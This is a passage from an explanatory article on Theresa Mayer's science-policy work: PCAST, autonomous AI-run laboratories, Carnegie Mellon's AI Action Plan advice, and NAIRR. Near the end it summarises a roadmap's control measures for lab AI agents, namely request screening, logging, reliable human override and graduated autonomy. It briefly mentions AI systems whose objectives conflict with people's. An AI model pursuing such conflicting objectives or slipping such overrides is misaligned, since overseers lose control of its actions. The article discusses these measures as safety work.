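Mayer's council also approved a review of federal computing research in December. PCAST's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021) lists her as a member, but Wall led the work. One recommendation was to coordinate microelectronics research more closely with nanotechnology, a field close to her own.

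### When did her membership end?

Her membership ended by early 2021, less than a year after she took the oath. President Joe Biden set up his own PCAST and revoked the 2019 order that had established Mayer's council in an order published on 1 February 2021, according to the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021).

### What became of the proposals?

In June 2020 Droegemeier promised that the council's work was "not a report that is going to sit on a shelf". Parts of its agenda went ahead, but most of them had started without PCAST.

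Congress passed the Industries of the Future Act as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2021. The act required OSTP to plan for doubling AI and quantum research spending by fiscal 2022, and for spending $10 billion a year on all the industries combined by 2025. It cannot count as a result of PCAST's advice, because senators had been working on the bill before the council adopted its June report, and the White House had already committed to doubling AI and quantum research.

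Spending did rise. OSTP gives these figures for federal research:

| Fiscal year | Non-defence AI | Quantum information science |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,115 million | $449 million |
| 2020 | $1,437 million | $672 million |
| 2021 (estimate) | $1,539 million | $793 million |
| 2022 (requested) | $1,670 million | $877 million |

Quantum funding almost doubled from 2019 to the 2022 request, while AI funding rose by half. The biggest AI increase came in fiscal 2020, and Congress had set that year's budget before PCAST made any recommendations. After that, AI funding grew by about 8% a year. It would have had to grow by about 25% a year from 2022 to reach $10 billion by 2030.

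The broader $10 billion goal was much easier to meet. OSTP counted $10.6 billion for 2022 by adding up all federal research on computing, quantum science and nanotechnology, and the same method gives $11.3 billion for 2020. OSTP acknowledged that the total counted some projects twice and left out most biotechnology. It had also expanded the original five industries to a list of 13 technologies.

The AI institutes came closest to what PCAST had asked for. There were seven by December 2020 and 18 by April 2022, all with industry partners. That was far short of one per state, and NSF had begun the programme before the council recommended expanding it.

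Neither the Industries of the Future Institutes nor the retraining boards appear in OSTP's 2022 report. The nearest thing to the institutes was a new NSF directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which Congress funded in March 2022. Like the institutes, it was meant to help turn research into practical applications in fields such as AI, biotechnology and quantum science. But it was a division of an existing federal agency, with none of the shared ownership or separate companies that PCAST had designed. NSF had already been moving in this direction. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told the December 2020 meeting that he had created a post for an adviser on turning research into applications and building partnerships.

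OSTP also set up an Industries of the Future Coordination Council, as the law required, to coordinate government programmes. Its founding members were all federal officials. Companies and universities, which PCAST had wanted as equal partners in the institutes, had no seats.

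## What has she argued about AI and public research infrastructure?

Mayer argues that the United States should build a national network of laboratories in which AI and robots do much of the experimental work. She does so in *Supercharging American Innovation*, an undated paper on Carnegie Mellon University's website that carries only her name. Most other statements on AI linked to her appear in papers with many authors or in documents the university issued.

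In her paper, Mayer writes that an idea can take years or decades to become a proven technology. She expects a national network to cut that time "from decades to months". It could help researchers design custom materials, predict earlier whether a drug is toxic, and replace "forever chemicals", industrial compounds that hardly break down in nature. More speculatively, she asks whether a patient could go from diagnosis to an affordable personalised treatment in less than a week.

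She wants national planning and funding for computing, data and experimental facilities, along with long-term research grants and training for scientists who will work with AI. She also asks for "regulatory flexibility", but does not name any rules she would relax.

### How an autonomous laboratory works

An autonomous laboratory repeats a cycle of experiments and uses each result to choose the next one. Suppose researchers want a brighter quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor crystal that glows:

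1. The researchers set the goal and the limits, such as which ingredients and temperatures are safe.
2. Software chooses a recipe. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts how well each untested recipe will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks a recipe that looks promising or one the model is very unsure about.
3. Robots mix the ingredients, and instruments measure the product.
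4. The software stores the result with the conditions that produced it, including temperature and instrument settings.
5. The model takes in the new result, and the cycle starts again.

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2025), in *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*, mention Smart Dope, a system that searches 10 trillion possible recipes for the best quantum dots. Nobody could test them all, so the choice in step 2 matters a great deal. In newer systems, a large language model plans the whole campaign and uses specialised methods such as Bayesian optimisation where they fit.

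Most autonomous laboratories still work in isolation. A scientist may have to make a material in one place, examine it in another and simulate it on a supercomputer somewhere else, and each site has its own software and security rules. The roadmap proposes the Autonomous Interconnected Science Lab Ecosystem (AISLE), a network with common controls for instruments, compatible data, and standard ways for AI agents at different institutions to pass work to each other.

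Mayer is one of the roadmap's 18 authors, and her own paper links to it. The names after the first are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

### Can laboratories deliver discoveries in months?

The best measured gains are in collecting data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that autonomous laboratories that run reactions in small streams of fluid have gathered data more than 100 times as efficiently as traditional batch methods. But if data collection takes up five years of a ten-year project, doing it 100 times faster still leaves about five years of other work. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, and a new material needs a factory that can make it.

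The roadmap's numerical targets are also much more modest than "decades to months". Going from 20 years to six months would be a 40-fold speedup. The targets include coordinating experiments three times as fast as people do and needing over 30% fewer experiments by sharing findings between at least three facilities.

A year later, Mayer and 27 co-authors reviewed the network's progress in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2026). They rated none of the 14 original milestones as achieved, six as partly achieved and seven as still open. They had redefined the other because the technology had changed. They thought the field as a whole had moved faster than they had expected, mostly because AI models and the software that connects them had improved. Work that required institutions to coordinate had moved much less.

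They also concluded that checking discoveries had become harder than producing them. Their main example is an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis showed that many were ordered versions of known disordered materials, and one compound had already been in the AI's training data. A published correction withdrew the claim that the compounds were new to science. The robots had worked properly, but the researchers had relied on automated analysis that fell below the standard of a human expert.

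AI has also had real successes. AI agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bound to variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and another system proposed uses for drugs that collaborating laboratories confirmed in cell or test-tube experiments. In both cases, people chose the problem and carried out the physical experiments. As of July 2026, the authors knew of no verified case in which an AI system had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it experimentally from start to finish.

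These doubts are more convincing because they come from people who want autonomous laboratories to succeed. Faster experiments are well established in some fields, but going from "decades to months" is still a hope.

### What Carnegie Mellon told the White House

Autonomous laboratories were also central to the university's advice on the federal AI Action Plan. Carnegie Mellon University's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, lists Mayer and Matthew Christian, an assistant vice president for research initiatives, as institutional contacts but does not name an author. Mayer may well have helped write or approve it, but the proposals are the university's.

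The university mainly asked for investment in embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or laboratory instruments. It argued that AI confined to computers cannot test its own hypotheses or do physical work. Embodied AI could ease labour shortages in farming, manufacturing and logistics, and take on dangerous jobs such as work in wildfires.

For science, the university proposed a platform on which language models would suggest experiments, under human guidance, and then run them in simulations or robotic laboratories. Shared laboratories could operate day and night, and researchers could send an experiment to whichever site had the right instrument, spare capacity or the lowest price. The university expected this to lower costs because many expensive instruments sit idle much of the time.

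Carnegie Mellon's second major request was for large public computing centres modelled on the national laboratories. Companies can afford far more computing power than universities, and they increasingly keep their AI research private. The university also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. It proposed a site where scientists could find and share datasets, much as programmers share code on GitHub.

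Carnegie Mellon stood to benefit from this spending. It runs the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center jointly with the University of Pittsburgh, and NSF lists the centre as a partner in a new national computing facility that NSF expects to support NAIRR.

### The university's safety proposals

The response also includes some fairly demanding rules for AI developers and users:

- **Validation.** Developers would have to test their systems, document the training data and disclose known limitations.
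- **Audits.** Independent researchers would be able to check models for fairness, reliability and long-term effects.
- **Liability.** Responsibility for harm could depend on how much control each party had. If a doctor acted on a faulty AI diagnosis, for example, the doctor and the developer might share the blame on that basis.
- **Biotechnology.** Developers would build in safeguards such as "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Testers would try to misuse the systems before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

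The university also wanted one national framework for autonomous vehicles and other embodied systems, so that companies would not face a patchwork of rules. It did not say which agency would enforce its proposals or exactly which systems they would cover.

But it also warned that too much regulation could slow drug discovery and other medical research. Rules that exposed trade secrets might also push important work into closed companies. This concern conflicts with the proposal to make developers document and disclose their training data, which companies often treat as a trade secret. Confidential access for auditors might solve part of the problem, but the university did not propose it.

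### How the Action Plan compares

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, four months after the university's response. The plan's three main subjects were innovation, infrastructure and international policy (House Science Committee hearing document, 2026).

The two documents take similar positions on laboratories. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to develop "automated cloud-enabled labs" with other agencies, research institutions and companies. The plan's rationale, much like Carnegie Mellon's, was that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run experiments on a larger scale. COSSA's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* notes that NSF was also supposed to invest in these laboratories and in datasets that AI can use.

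The university and the White House differ most on regulation. The White House wanted to deregulate private AI development, though it supported some safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists research on interpretability (how models work internally), model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity. But the plan did not adopt the university's approach to liability or its general requirements for validation and independent audits.

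The similarities are weak evidence that the university influenced the plan, because national laboratories were already building their own autonomous laboratories. The response also allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so a borrowed idea would be hard to trace.

The plan's most obvious weakness was funding. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the plan gave NSF many new tasks, including expanding NAIRR, while the administration was "gutting" the agency.

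### Where NAIRR stands now

NAIRR has nevertheless grown since NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. In its first two and a half years, it connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). One team used it to train a model that identifies crop pests and diseases, and another worked on automating radiation treatment plans for cervical cancer, as NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes.

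In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) gives $35 million as the total, although Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had reported it as annual spending.

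The NSF award pays for coordination, a single web portal, training and user support. NSF does not allow the centre to spend the money on the computers that researchers use, which federal agencies and companies provide. NSF is funding more capacity separately, through a $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs announced in August 2026. Carnegie Mellon has therefore got much of the access and permanence it wanted for NAIRR, but the operations centre does not by itself provide the large public computing centres the university asked for.

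NAIRR's legal position is less secure. On 29 April 2026, senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). The House version had passed the full committee by late June (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Without such a law, a future administration could drop the programme more easily.

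Public computing can also make researchers dependent on government. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against government influence as well as corporate influence.

### Is computing the main shortage?

In *Unlocking American Research Dominance*, another paper on Carnegie Mellon University's website, Aaron Bartnick identifies four obstacles to using AI in science: too few people who understand both AI and a scientific field, too little usable data, algorithms that find correlations but not causes, and limited computing and energy. He considers the first two the most important.

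Scientists spend years mastering one method and often prefer to keep using it rather than retrain in AI. Many scientific datasets are small, complex, or stored in formats that computers cannot easily read. Still more information is inaccessible because it is behind journal paywalls or in private datasets. Bartnick recommends funding interdisciplinary doctorates and helping pay to open journals to AI and the public.

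Bartnick says only that computing is generally no worse a problem for science than for other uses of AI, so it could still be in short supply. NAIRR serves researchers with different needs. A chemist applying an existing model may mainly need good data, while a computer scientist training a large new model needs thousands of expensive chips. Bartnick gives no figures for the four obstacles, which the university was still working to measure when he wrote.

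Mayer's proposals include data standards and training, so any disagreement with Bartnick is mostly about emphasis. Autonomous laboratories could help with the data problem because they record every experiment in a consistent form, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues caution in their 2026 roadmap that automation produces a lot of raw data while well-documented, high-quality data remain scarce. On this evidence, a national programme that bought computers and robots but neglected people and data would probably disappoint.

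### The mathematics institute and the AI Science Foundry

Two NSF awards have since let Carnegie Mellon try out parts of this agenda. The first, in 2025, funded the Institute for Computer-Assisted Reasoning in Mathematics, a three-year pilot also supported by the Simons Foundation. Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy, directs it. In its March response, the university had asked for a common proof-checking system based on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

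Mayer said that AI and formal methods were "transforming the landscape of mathematical research", according to Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing*. A year later, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in their 2026 roadmap that the strongest claims of autonomous discovery had so far come from mathematics and computation, because a machine can check the results.

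Success in mathematics does not carry over directly to laboratory science, where only a physical measurement can show that a new alloy is strong or that a drug works.

The second award, in July 2026, is a more direct test of Mayer's argument. NSF chose Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry as one of the first sites in a national network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely. The award is worth up to $20 million over four years, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*. The Foundry connects more than 80 robotically controlled instruments for biology, chemistry and materials science. Its first projects include heat-resistant aluminium alloys for aircraft engines, polymers for data centres and robots, pigments from microbes, and organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs) for personalised medicine.

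Mayer said the Foundry would let scientists "ask bigger questions" and "dramatically shorten the path from idea to discovery". The university's announcement, worded slightly more cautiously than her earlier paper, says discovery times could fall "from decades to years — or even months". It describes plans and does not report results. To test whether the Foundry achieves them, researchers would need to compare its cost and speed with those of ordinary laboratories working on the same problems, and have other laboratories repeat its findings.

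### What has she said about AI risk?

Mayer does not appear to have published a personal view on the dangers of AI. *Supercharging American Innovation* does not discuss them, although its reading list includes a call for biosecurity safeguards in generative AI tools.

Mayer's name and title appear at the end of Carnegie Mellon University's November 2023 *CMU Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. The statement mentions AI's "safe and secure use" but mainly describes the university's institutes and training plans. Because it is titled as a university statement, it is weak evidence of her own views.

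In March 2025 she held a public conversation with DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, at a conference on the ethics and governance of generative AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* quotes many of the speakers, but not Mayer.

The 2026 roadmap comes closest. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that remotely operated laboratories make it easier for people without much training to run sophisticated experiments, including harmful ones. Someone could design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. They want laboratories to screen requests before robots act on them, keep records of what each AI agent does, and make sure people can reliably override it. They say an agent should get more freedom only as evidence of its reliability builds up, with tighter limits where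 its actions are costly, risky or hard to reverse.

Mayer presumably agrees with these recommendations, but the roadmap has 28 authors and her own contribution is unknown. The roadmap mentions AI systems whose objectives conflict with people's, but it is almost entirely about laboratories and does not address whether people could lose control of AI more generally.
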